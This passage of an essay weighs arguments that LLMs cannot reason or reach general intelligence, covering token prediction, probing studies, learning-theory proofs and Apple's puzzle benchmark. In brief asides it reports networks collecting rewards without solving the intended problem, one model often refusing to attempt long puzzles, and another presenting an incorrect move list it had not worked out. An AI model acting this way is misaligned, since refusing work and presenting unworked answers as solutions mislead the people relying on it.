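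Some people who use the phrase don't draw the sceptical conclusion. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who says that an LLM does next-token prediction as a matter of engineering fact, and that this is "sufficient for solving previously unseen reasoning problems".

#### Where to stop

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber ask why critics stop at tokens when they describe what an LLM does. The model produces tokens by arithmetic alone, so a strict critic should say that it just crunches numbers and has nothing to do with words. Hardly anyone says this, because developers adjusted the numbers so that the model would predict words. But developers then adjust them again to make the model answer questions or give advice, so by the same reasoning it is also a question answerer.

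They compare this with Play-Doh, which began as wallpaper cleaner. After children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40, by contrast, is still a water displacer, because its makers never redesigned it for the rusty hinges people use it on.

This is a sensible account of what an LLM is *for*, but it is less informative about what an LLM can do, since WD-40 loosens a hinge whatever its makers intended. Their argument about explanation is more useful here. Suppose one model is good at baseball questions and bad at baking questions, and another is the opposite. Both predict tokens, so prediction can't explain the difference. An explanation has to describe what each model has learned about baseball or baking.

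Researchers can sometimes find such explanations inside a model. In 2025 a team at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second ending in "rabbit". Activity representing "rabbit" appeared before the model wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The model writes one token at a time, but it had chosen its rhyme in advance. That is planning in the ordinary performance sense, though it doesn't show that the model knows what a rabbit is.

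### Looking for a world inside the network

Researchers can also test the 2021 paper's claim that there is no model of the world behind the text. The best-known early experiment used Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the kind used in LLMs on the moves of 20 million computer-generated games. The training data contained only lists of squares, such as "E3", with no mention of a board. The network learned to choose a legal next move more than 99.9% of the time.

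The researchers then trained a second small network, called a probe, to read the position of the discs from the first network's internal activity. The probe got about 1.7% of the squares wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. A probe may find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also altered the activity to represent a disc of the other colour. The network then produced moves that were legal on the altered board.

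So training on sequences alone can produce an internal model of whatever generated the sequences. Bender, Gebru and colleagues had said that the text couldn't have such a model behind it, which was wrong as a general claim about this kind of training. But Othello is an easy case, because the list of moves fixes the position of every disc, while a sentence about a cat on a mat leaves out most of the room. The network also connects "E3" only with other squares, and the people who read the probe supplied the knowledge that the network was representing discs on a board.

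The Anthropic team found something similar for facts about the real world. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku internally represented Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the model answered Sacramento. A memorised answer to a question about Dallas wouldn't have changed this way. The experiment shows that the model combined two facts in this case, but not that it always does.

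In another 2025 study, with a less favorable result, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions well, then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's law of gravitation should have done this easily. Instead, the forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law, which changed with the sample of solar systems. The network had learned rules of thumb that were good enough for predicting positions.

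Failing to learn Newton's law doesn't show that the network understood nothing about planets. By that reasoning, Ptolemy understood nothing about them either, though he predicted their positions in the second century without the law. Good predictions don't show which model produced them, whether they come from a network or an astronomer, so researchers have to look for a model of each subject separately. Even finding a complete model wouldn't settle the inner claim, because Searle would say that a network with a perfect map of Texas just has more symbols.

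### The critics in 2026

Bender has not been persuaded. In 2025 she told Quanta Magazine that the shift towards chatbots, which she calls "synthetic text-extruding machines", was a dead end. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article published in June 2026, she argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies (Bender, 2026). She thinks that claims about a model's capabilities extrapolate from its scores on limited sets of test questions, and that they are unsupported without a theory of how the system gets those scores. She suggests that when testers report that an LLM is reasoning, they may be misreading the output of a system that only models which word forms occur together.

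Few people could meet that standard. Examiners give teenagers driving licences even though nobody has a full theory of how a teenager's brain drives a car. Bender could fairly answer that examiners know a lot about teenagers, and that a test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. This is a good reason to vary the questions and look inside the model, as researchers did in the Othello and Dallas experiments. Those experiments don't provide a complete theory, but they are evidence that the models studied do more than track which words go together.

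Bender also rejects the idea that the brain is a computer, which she thinks underlies Altman's tweet. She notes that people have explained the nervous system by the technology of their day, from hydraulic machinery in Descartes's time to pianos and telephone wiring, and that the computer may be only the latest of these metaphors. She may be right, but the reply to "it just predicts tokens" relies only on the fact that brains consist of cells, none of which understands English. That would be true even if the brain were nothing like a computer.

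Bender's objection is partly moral. Her February lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (Bender, 2026), lists the computational metaphor among the ways AI research and marketing dehumanise people. Someone who tells a grieving friend that she is just a stochastic parrot would deserve that criticism. But putting a person in the machine's place to test a premise works only because everyone agrees that the person understands.

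## Mathematical arguments that machines cannot learn general intelligence

Bender and Koller argued that text lacks something a learner needs. Other critics argue that better data wouldn't help, because learning itself has mathematical limits. Their arguments are usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most people take to mean AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Like Gödel's theorem, the mathematics they rely on is mostly sound, so we should check whether it supports their conclusions about machines.

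### No Free Lunch

Suppose there are three closed boxes, each containing a red or a blue ball. You open two and find a red ball in each. What colour is the third ball?

There are eight ways to fill three boxes with one red or blue ball each. Two of them start with two reds, and the third ball is red in one and blue in the other. The same is true of every other pair of colours in the first two boxes, so any rule for guessing the third ball is right in exactly four of the eight cases. Most people who found two reds would guess red for the third, but guessing the same colour again is right no more often than guessing the opposite colour.

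Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove the general result by the same kind of counting. Suppose there are *n* questions with *k* possible answers each, and a learner has seen the correct answers to *m* of them. Then *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ complete answer sheets agree with what the learner has seen. For any question still unseen, each possible answer appears on an equal share of those sheets:

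$$\frac{k^{\,n-m-1}}{k^{\,n-m}}=\frac{1}{k}$$

So, averaged over all possible problems, no learner beats guessing, and no learner beats any other. Mathematicians call this No Free Lunch.

In the paper's own example, an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range. It has turned 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. What will it do to 0? Nearly everyone says 0, but about 288 quintillion rules fit the three observations, and each possible answer has 15 quintillion of them on its side. One rule that fits is

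$$x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$$

with multiples of 19 removed, and it turns 0 into 9. Someone who expects 0 has an inductive bias, which is a preference among explanations that fit the data equally well. Experience can't justify the bias on its own. It would have to show that future problems will resemble past ones, and No Free Lunch applies to the sequence of problems too.

People who use the theorem against general AI reason like this:

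1. An AI system learns by some algorithm.
2. No learning algorithm beats guessing when averaged over all possible problems.
3. So no AI system can learn in general.

A person with the three boxes is also right in four cases out of eight. Ebtekar and colleagues show that evolution has the same limit. They imagine creatures that each inherit a fixed rule for turning numbers into numbers and survive each day only if that rule gives the right answer. If the first generation contains every rule in equal numbers, the creatures that survive tests on 4, 8 and 11 over the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth. So if No Free Lunch prevented machines from learning, it would also have prevented natural selection from producing anything that learns.

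People and machines face only some of all possible problems. A rule picked at random from the 288 quintillion would almost certainly be a patternless list of numbers, which nobody needs to learn. The problems that arise in practice are full of patterns, and a learner whose bias suits those patterns can beat chance on them, though it does worse on problems that never arise. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that life started with a useful bias because molecules form simple circuits more easily than complicated ones. Neural networks have biases too, and the paper cites evidence that the leading AI systems roughly approximate an ideal learner that favours short programs.

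#### Researchers who say that humans are not general either

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, accepts that the argument applies to humans too. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which he co-wrote, uses No Free Lunch to argue that no AI or person could be good at every computable task. Many regard Magnus Carlsen as the best human chess player ever, but programs that are not especially hard to write can beat him. Bats navigate by echoes far better than we do. According to the paper, people feel general only because they cannot see what they are bad at.

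That position is consistent, but one of the supporting arguments is weak. The paper argues that a system dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but a child who has learnt long multiplication can use that one method for infinitely many sums.

In December 2025 LeCun argued about this in public with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but said that brains and AI models are still general because in theory they can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough time, memory or attention, so in practice they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two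 sides define "general" differently, but neither definition separates people from machines.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) sensibly concludes from the theorem that "general learning" has no meaning until someone specifies the problems the learner will face. If those are the problems that people face, the claim that a machine could learn to solve them is definite, and average performance over all possible problems has no bearing on it. LeCun and his co-authors don't think machines will fall short of people either. They want AI that adapts quickly and exceeds humans at anything important, so citing them gives little support to a claim that machines can never match us.

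### Dr Ingenia's problem

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (Iris van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) defines its problem through an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants a program that behaves like a human. She has examples that each pair a situation with something a person might do in it.

Her conditions are generous. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and her co-authors also grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists. And the standard is very low. Let *B* be all the behaviours the program could produce, and *B*ₛ the ones a person might show in situation *s*. The program *A* has to choose one of these only slightly more often than chance:

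$$\Pr\big[A(s)\in B_s\big]\ \ge\ \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\varepsilon$$

If two out of ten behaviours would be human-like, choosing at random succeeds 20% of the time, and a program that succeeds 21% of the time might be good enough. Dr Ingenia doesn't even have to find such a program every time she tries.

The paper's theorem is that her problem is intractable, meaning that the work needed to solve it grows explosively as the descriptions of situations get longer. If each extra bit doubled the work, a description of 1,000 bits, about 125 letters of text, would take more than 10³⁰⁰ steps.

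The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. You get strings of 0s and 1s, each labeled 0 or 1. You are promised that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and you have to say which. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this puzzle is intractable, assuming, roughly, P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

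Suppose Dr Ingenia had a quick method. You could give it the labelled strings as though they were situations and behaviours, then test the resulting program on fresh strings. If the program beat chance, a good predictor would exist, and if it kept failing after many attempts, there would almost certainly be none. Her method would solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so she cannot have such a method.

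Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that gets human behaviour wrong in exponentially many situations. They say the same of systems meant to have only one broad human capacity, such as language or reasoning.

#### Guerzhoy's reply

The problem is in the words "as though". The strings in the puzzle can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, whereas human behaviour is one particular source with a great deal of structure. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the paper introduces 𝒟 as the distribution of human behaviour but lets 𝒟 be almost any distribution in the proof. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn quickly from every source, which computer scientists already knew. It does not show that human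 behaviour is one of the hard sources.

Guerzhoy supports this with a different kind of substitution, replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a collection that researchers use to test image recognition. Every line of the proof stays the same, so learning to label the photographs should be intractable too, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

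Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour does include almost everything, since a person with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm. Guerzhoy doubts that people do carry out arbitrary algorithms. Even if they do, the examples may be much easier to learn from if they include the person's written working. Without the working, some behaviour is impossible to predict, such as a message encrypted with a secret random key. But a human observer couldn't predict that message either, and nobody would think her less intelligent for it.

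The low standard is also a problem for van Rooij's conclusion. For an LLM, the text so far can be treated as the situation and the next token as the behaviour. If 100 tokens out of 32,000 would be plausible, random choice finds one about 0.3% of the time. LLMs find one nearly every time, so they easily meet the standard for written language. Van Rooij says that existing systems must fail to meet it, but infers this mainly from the theorem. Van Rooij could answer that success with texts of one length doesn't show how fast the difficulty grows. That is true, but the rate matters only if it puts the situations that people deal with out of reach, and the proof doesn't show that it does.

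#### Childhood and evolution

We can also put a child in Dr Ingenia's place. The child has far fewer examples, many of them garbled, yet within a few years she talks and behaves much like the people around her. If human thought is computation, as the paper grants, then she uses some learning method, and the theorem is supposed to cover them all. Applied to human behaviour, the theorem would show that she could not have learned to behave as she does.

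One reply is that a child is born with a brain that evolved to learn from other people. There is good evidence for this, but it only means that the child has a suitable inductive bias, and the theorem allows Dr Ingenia any bias she likes. Some networks learn easily from photographs because they are built to detect the same pattern in every part of the picture. Perhaps nobody will ever find biases that suit human behaviour as well as this one suits photographs, but Guerzhoy notes that nobody has proved that finding them is impossible.

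Evolution first had to produce the child's brain. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) asks what would follow if producing beings with human language were intractable. In that case, since a physical process on Earth did produce them, either P = NP or we owe our existence to exponentially unlikely luck. Evolution had a whole planet and about four billion years, which allows far fewer than 10³⁰⁰ steps.

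Van Rooij could reasonably answer that evolution didn't have to match behaviours set in advance. It kept whatever survived, and we call some of the result human. This is much easier than matching a preset target. But engineers could also avoid a preset target by building a machine that is intelligent without behaving like a person. And the answer doesn't apply to the child, who does have to match a target because she has to learn the language her parents already speak.

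If the argument proved that machines cannot learn what people learn, then it would also prove that people cannot learn it. Van Rooij and her co-authors also object to people who call AGI inevitable because it is possible in principle. This objection is stronger and doesn't need a theorem, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

### A gamble that pays on average

Landgrebe and Smith argued in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is mathematically impossible, and they defended that view this October. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) argues that human behaviour is non-ergodic, so no sample of it can prepare a machine for future behaviour.

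If one person rolls a die 1,000 times, the average will be close to 3.5. If 1,000 people roll a die once each, the average will also be close to 3.5. A process is ergodic if these two kinds of average agree in the long run, so that following one case for long enough tells you about all of them:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}X_t=E[X]$$

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble from Ole Peters. In each round you toss a coin, and your wealth is multiplied by 1.5 for heads and by 0.6 for tails. The average factor is

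$$\tfrac12(1.5)+\tfrac12(0.6)=1.05$$

which looks like a gain of 5% a round. But a player who gets one head and one tail has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original money. The typical factor per round is therefore √0.9, or about 0.949, which is a loss of about 5%. Suppose that many people start with $100 and play 100 rounds. Their average wealth should be about $13,150, but a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 cents, and about 86% of players lose money. A few very lucky people have nearly all of it.

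Training a machine learning model makes its average error small on a set of examples. Statistical theory only guarantees that the error will stay small if later cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith say that people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that depend on their history, so later cases will always differ from earlier ones and the guarantee never applies.

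The gamble is an awkward example of this. A player's wealth is non-ergodic, but someone who watches a few dozen rounds can learn the two factors and the fairness of the coin, which are all there is to know about the game and stay the same in every round. Landgrebe and Smith warn that such a simple case doesn't carry over to complex systems such as organisms. But then the difficulty comes from the complexity, not the lack of ergodicity, and they would need to show separately that nothing can learn a complex system well enough to act in it.

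A learner can also lose its statistical guarantee and still succeed. A woman who learned to drive in Leeds will usually manage in Rome, even though the traffic there comes from a different distribution and she has no statistical guarantee that she will.

#### The brain as an exception

The woman from Leeds has learned from a limited sample of a changing world, just as a machine has. If nothing that learns this way could respond well to new situations, she couldn't either. Landgrebe and Smith exempt her by writing that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", an ability they call intelligence.

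We can check how much people can do without preparation. In 1954 researchers at the University of Illinois tested 20 pilots who had not learned to fly by instruments, in conditions that simulated flying into cloud. All 20 lost control of the aircraft, after about three minutes on average, whereas pilots who have trained for cloud fly through it every day. The untrained pilots' sense of balance, which had served them well on the ground, made them feel level when they were turning.

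Landgrebe and Smith may mean only that people can handle a situation without having rehearsed that exact one, which is certainly true. A tourist can find her way around a city she has never seen, but she has spent decades in other cities and has a brain that evolved for navigation. If that experience and evolution count as preparation, she has had plenty. If only rehearsal of the exact situation counts, then an LLM also does without it when it correctly answers a question that nobody has asked before. So Landgrebe and Smith exempt humans from their argument by assuming a difference between humans and machines.

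Landgrebe and Smith are materialists and don't claim that the difference is supernatural. One objection is that if the brain is a physical system, and a computer can simulate any finite physical system, then a computer could do whatever a brain does. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a principle of this kind for quantum computers in 1985. Landgrebe and Smith answer that his principle is a conjecture. They add that a simulation would need the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, as well as of the brain's surroundings, and that nobody could ever obtain these. They also say that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of a non-ergodic process, and would be no better at forecasting an open environment.

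The point about particles is a strong reason to think that nobody will copy a living brain that way. But making something intelligent doesn't require a copy. Parents produce intelligent children without measuring any particles. Landgrebe and Smith believe that a computer needs an adequate mathematical model of whatever it reproduces, and that complex systems allow only partial models. They count LLMs among the partial ones. But how good a partial model has to be depends on the task. Astronomers don't have a complete model of the Sun and Moon, yet they can predict eclipses years ahead.

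Their last reply would disqualify a real brain as well as a simulated one. A real brain also follows a single course and cannot forecast an open environment, yet they say it responds adequately. An exact simulation that received the same signals from the world would respond in the same way.

#### Material that is absent from training

Landgrebe and Smith also predict that tests with constantly renewed material will show that machines cannot cope with token sequences absent from their training. This is a claim about performance, so evidence can refute it.

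Taken literally, Landgrebe and Smith's claim was false before they made it. Almost any paragraph that a user types into an LLM is a new sequence. GPT-3 got most three-digit additions right in 2020, although few of them appeared in its training text. In August 2026, two months before their paper, Claude found a previously unknown result about the zeros of the zeta function, which therefore cannot have been in its training data.

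A weaker version, that models do worse on unfamiliar material, has better support. Landgrebe and Smith cite SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models scored close to 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its results on this benchmark, partly because several developers' models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Leading models at first scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark that draws on code that is not publicly available.

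Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that some of that gap reflects harder problems, and that a faulty benchmark cannot show that an ability is absent. But a score of 23% is surprising if these systems cannot cope with anything new. People also do worse on unfamiliar problems, which is why students practise on old exam papers.

### Pain on a scale of one to ten

*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) proves that if a prompt leaves out something a model needs to know, the model will make some errors no matter how much training it has had.

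In their example, a patient's pain can have any severity from 0 to 1, and the right treatment depends on the exact value. The patient reports it on a ten-point scale. Severities of 0.41 and 0.48 both come out as "5", so an LLM that receives only this number cannot tell them apart. If all severities within a step are equally likely, its best guess is the middle of the step, 0.45, and its average squared error is

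$$\frac{\Delta^2}{12}=\frac{0.1^2}{12}\approx 0.0008$$

where Δ is the width of the step. More training data or a larger model will not reduce this error.

The error is small here, but the result holds whenever the possible tasks carry more information than the model receives. The model then cannot distinguish some tasks from one another and must get some of them wrong. The paper relates this to the No Free Lunch theorems, since a model cannot select the right bias without identifying its task.

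If a doctor hears only "five" over the telephone, she cannot tell 0.41 from 0.48 either. Mguni and colleagues acknowledge that a clinician and an LLM would receive identical input. Doctors usually do better because they can see the patient, press where it hurts and ask whether it was worse yesterday. An LLM can ask questions too, and Mguni and colleagues expect that images and external memory would reduce the problem. They point out that a model still has to compress everything it receives into a finite internal state, but a doctor's memory is also finite.

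They prove a second limit, which comes from safety rules. Suppose a developer prevents a model from giving any patient more than a 60% chance of needing urgent care. If the true chance is 90%, the model has to give the wrong figure, even if it has worked out the right one. A nurse under the same rule couldn't report more than 60% either.

The paper concludes that LLMs are not universal problem solvers "through prompting alone". That is correct, and substituting humans for LLMs doesn't undermine it, because the paper never claims that people could solve every problem from a written request. The result is useful when someone cites a wrong answer as proof of a model's limits. We should first ask whether a capable person could have answered correctly from the same prompt.

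### What a limit theorem would have to show

A theorem can show that a machine cannot do something people can. Minsky and Papert proved that a single-layer perceptron, whatever its weights, cannot work out whether a stair light is on from the positions of the two switches that control it. The theorem is about a specific machine and a specific task, and people perform that task easily.

A theorem that applied to every learning machine but not to people would have to concern the tasks people manage in the real world, not an average over all possible tasks or the hardest source of data anyone could construct. Its premises would have to be false of people who have the same information, time and tools as the machine. If people were exempt because of something innate or learned, the theorem would also have to show that engineers could not give a machine anything that did the same job.

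A theorem about one method would be easier to find. By adolescence a child has heard about a hundred million words, while developers train LLMs on trillions. A proof that no network of a certain design could learn a language from a hundred million words, even with everything else a child sees and hears, would show a real difference between such networks and children, though an engineer could respond by changing the design.

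## Arguments from the mistakes that machines make

Most people who doubt that LLMs can reason are thinking of a mistake the models made rather than a theorem. In 2024, for example, many LLMs gave two as the number of r's in "strawberry", and users shared the mistake as proof that the models couldn't think.

In the three-line form:

1. This model fails a simple task.
2. Nothing that fails a simple task can reason.
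3. So this model cannot reason.

People also get simple problems wrong. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman reported that more than half of the students who tried this problem at Harvard, MIT and Princeton got it wrong. Those students can reason, so getting a simple problem wrong does not show that someone cannot reason.

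Scott Alexander made a similar substitution in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s, had collected ridiculous answers from OpenAI's GPT models. Alexander put the same questions to a five-year-old. Small children say many ridiculous things, but nobody concludes from this that they will never learn to reason.

A more careful sceptic could say that nothing can reason if it fails a task that every reasoning person passes. The example of the students doesn't refute this, but the sceptic has to find out how people do on the same task. Counting the r's in "strawberry" is harder for an LLM than it looks, because the model receives the word as a few tokens, not ten letters. The closest human equivalent is to hear the word and count its r's without writing it down. Most adults can still do that, but it is harder than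 counting letters on a page.

### Matched conditions

A comparison is fair only under matched conditions, with the same task, instructions, time and tools for both sides. Researchers can break this rule without noticing, as happened in a study of sentences like this one:

> The doctors that the bicyclist by the trees visits are old.

In a sentence whose subject is "bicyclist", a reader who reaches "trees" must choose between "visit" and "visits". The singular subject requires "visits", but the plurals "doctors" and "trees" make "visit" tempting. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that GPT-2 did worse than chance on the hardest sentences of this kind, while people had done better in an earlier experiment.

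Lampinen (2024) noticed in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* that the human participants had first done 40 practice trials and were told after every answer whether it was right. The models got only the beginning of a sentence. Internet text includes hurried forum comments full of mistakes, so a model trained on it would not necessarily predict a grammatical continuation.

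Lampinen therefore put a few correct sentences before each question, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy." With two short examples, a model called Chinchilla made fewer errors than the people in every condition, and with eight, its error rate was below 10% in all of them. A model one-tenth the size also beat the people. None of the test sentences appeared in the training text. When Lampinen looked again at the human results, people seemed to be near chance when they first saw the hardest sentences, even after the practice trials.

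The conditions still didn't match exactly. The people were tested in Italian and the models in English, and the people could wait until the end of a sentence before reporting an error. Chinchilla had also been trained on far more text than any person has read. So the result doesn't show that Chinchilla is better at grammar than people, but it removes the earlier reason for thinking that such models can't handle nested sentences.

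Matching conditions can also mean taking an advantage away from the machine. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that people, unlike algorithms, get tired after many trials.

### Inflated humans

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging animals or machines against an inflated picture of human ability. For example, critics who distrust a neural network because nobody can see how it reached its decision assume that people can see how they reach their own. Buckner argues that human decisions are opaque too. Critics also complain that networks learn to collect rewards without solving the problem they were meant to solve. Some students do the same when they try to learn only what will be on the exam.

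Another complaint is that networks need too much data. Buckner replies that human learning involves more examples than common sense supposes. A child who plays with one cup for a minute sees it from hundreds of angles, and it is not obvious that this should count as only one example. But this reply doesn't explain every difference. The Go program AlphaGo played more than 100 million games against versions of itself, while Buckner estimates that its opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. This difference in how the two learned doesn't show that AlphaGo played Go any less well.

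Psychologists also distinguish performance, which is how well someone does on a test, from competence, which is the underlying ability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies this distinction to machines and asks when a strange failure shows a deep difference from people and when the difference is only superficial. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, point out that a student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a student who panics can perform badly despite having it. They observe that researchers readily suspect LLMs of succeeding without competence, as the cheating student does, but seldom consider that LLMs might fail despite having it, as the panicking student does.

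An LLM can fail a test of one ability because the test also requires another. In one dispute that Millière and Rathkopf describe, researchers gave models puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" (The answer is MNQ.) Models did well with the normal alphabet and worse with a scrambled one. Some researchers concluded that the models couldn't reason by analogy. Others answered that the scrambled version also tested counting along an unfamiliar list, which LLMs did badly without a programming tool.

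This kind of defence can be abused, since one can always blame a failure on something other than the missing ability. Anyone who offers it should name the obstacle, remove it and see whether the model then succeeds. Lampinen did this with the example sentences.

### Apple's four puzzles

The most famous recent argument from mistakes appeared in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules:

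- **Tower of Hanoi:** Move a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 discs take 31 moves and 10 discs take 1,023.
- **Checker Jumping:** Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line with one empty space. A checker can slide forward into the space or jump over one checker of the other colour. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
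- **River Crossing:** Get several actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Three pairs need 11 crossings.
- **Blocks World:** Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern by moving only the top block of a stack.

The models, all from early 2025 or earlier, included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They had no tools and got 25 attempts at each size, and most could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked each move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

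On the smallest puzzles, ordinary LLMs did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium ones the reasoning models were ahead, and on large ones both scored close to zero. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi with 5 discs almost every time but hardly ever with 8. In the river-crossing puzzle, it failed to get three pairs across, often going wrong by the fourth crossing. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model's accuracy collapsed, the model began to write less reasoning, although it had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

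### What went wrong on the long puzzles

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, repeated the Tower of Hanoi experiment and read what the models wrote. With 9 or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that working through the moves by hand would take too many tokens. It then gave the correct general method and an incorrect list of moves that it had not worked out. Claude Opus 4, a newer model, often refused to try. Not working through the moves would explain why a model writes less reasoning.

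Some answers were also too long to write. The 15-disc solution has 32,767 moves, which none of the models had room for. Apple's researchers have since removed the puzzles with more than 12 discs. Even 12 may be too many, because the prompt told the model to write out the complete list while thinking and again in its answer. If a move takes about ten tokens, writing the 4,095 moves twice takes about 82,000 tokens.

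Neither objection explains the failures with 8 discs. The solution takes 255 moves, which fit easily within the length limit, yet the first mistake typically came after only 40 or 50. Shojaee and colleagues make this point in a reply to their critics, as does Marcus in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. They are right that the length limit cannot explain every failure.

#### The size of the boat

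Chan also objected that some of the river crossings were impossible. Under the rules, a three-person boat can take at most five pairs across, and six pairs need a four-person boat. By Chan's account, Apple had used a three-person boat in every puzzle with more than two pairs. The revised paper uses a two-person boat for two or three pairs and a three-person boat for four or five. It drops the puzzles with six or more pairs, but the reason it gives is that a four-person boat changes the nature of the puzzle and makes it a worse test of planning.

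This reason is sound, since with four seats one pair can row the others over, a pair at a time. But a model can't show poor planning by failing to solve a puzzle that has no solution, so the critics were right about the larger crossings. As Apple's researchers pointed out, that still leaves the three-pair puzzle, which the models got wrong even though it can be solved in only 11 crossings.

That small puzzle is better evidence for a weakness than the Tower of Hanoi with 10 discs, because the length of the answer can't explain the failure. Chan strengthened the case by finding that models did much better when the puzzle was about jealous husbands or missionaries and cannibals, as it usually is in books, than when it was about actors and agents. This suggests that they partly remembered the solution. But the case still needs a comparison that Apple's researchers didn't run, with people who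 have never seen the puzzle, get one attempt, and must write down all 11 crossings without an illegal one.

#### 1,023 moves by hand

Chan admitted that he would almost certainly make a mistake writing out the 1,023 moves for 10 discs, and would write a program instead. If failing at a puzzle this long showed that a model cannot reason, it would also show that humans like Chan cannot reason.

Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, says that a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn the Tower of Hanoi. But the child has the discs in front of her, so she can see the position after every move and take a move back. A model that writes a list of moves has to work out from its earlier moves where each disc is. For the conditions to match, the child would have to write out her moves without the discs.

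Iman Mirzadeh, one of the lead researchers, told Marcus that they were not claiming that humans have no limits. When the researchers gave the models the method for solving the puzzle and asked them only to follow it, the models did no better. Mirzadeh took this as a sign that the models' "process is not logical and intelligent".

Chan argues that the models had already learned the method for the Tower of Hanoi but had trouble carrying it out hundreds of times. A person who knows how to do long multiplication won't multiply two 50-digit numbers more reliably because someone reminds her how. Shojaee and colleagues responded by repeating the experiment with Checker Jumping, whose solution is less well known, and giving the models the method didn't help there either. But that method was to try every possible move and go back when stuck, so the models still had to search for the right moves.

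### A higher standard for machines

Marcus concedes that many people fail to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 8 discs, but replies, "We have every right to expect machines to do things we can't." Calculators don't make arithmetic errors, and an ordinary program solves the puzzle perfectly. He wants AGI to combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability, and he doesn't want to entrust infrastructure to a system that can't carry out a simple procedure.

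This is a good argument against letting an LLM run a long calculation without tools when a mistake would matter. It also shows that the models of 2025 were not AGI by Marcus's definition, which is stricter than one that requires only what people can do. It doesn't show that they couldn't reason, since an accountant can think even if we wouldn't rely on her to do long calculations without a calculator.

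Nearly all these models could write the short program that solves the puzzle. Marcus counts this as a success for combining neural networks with symbolic AI, while Shojaee and colleagues say that allowing tools would defeat the purpose of the test. They compare the test to a maths exam in which students must integrate by hand even though software could do it. A teacher may set such an exam, but she wouldn't usually require a thousand lines of working and give no marks if there is a single mistake.

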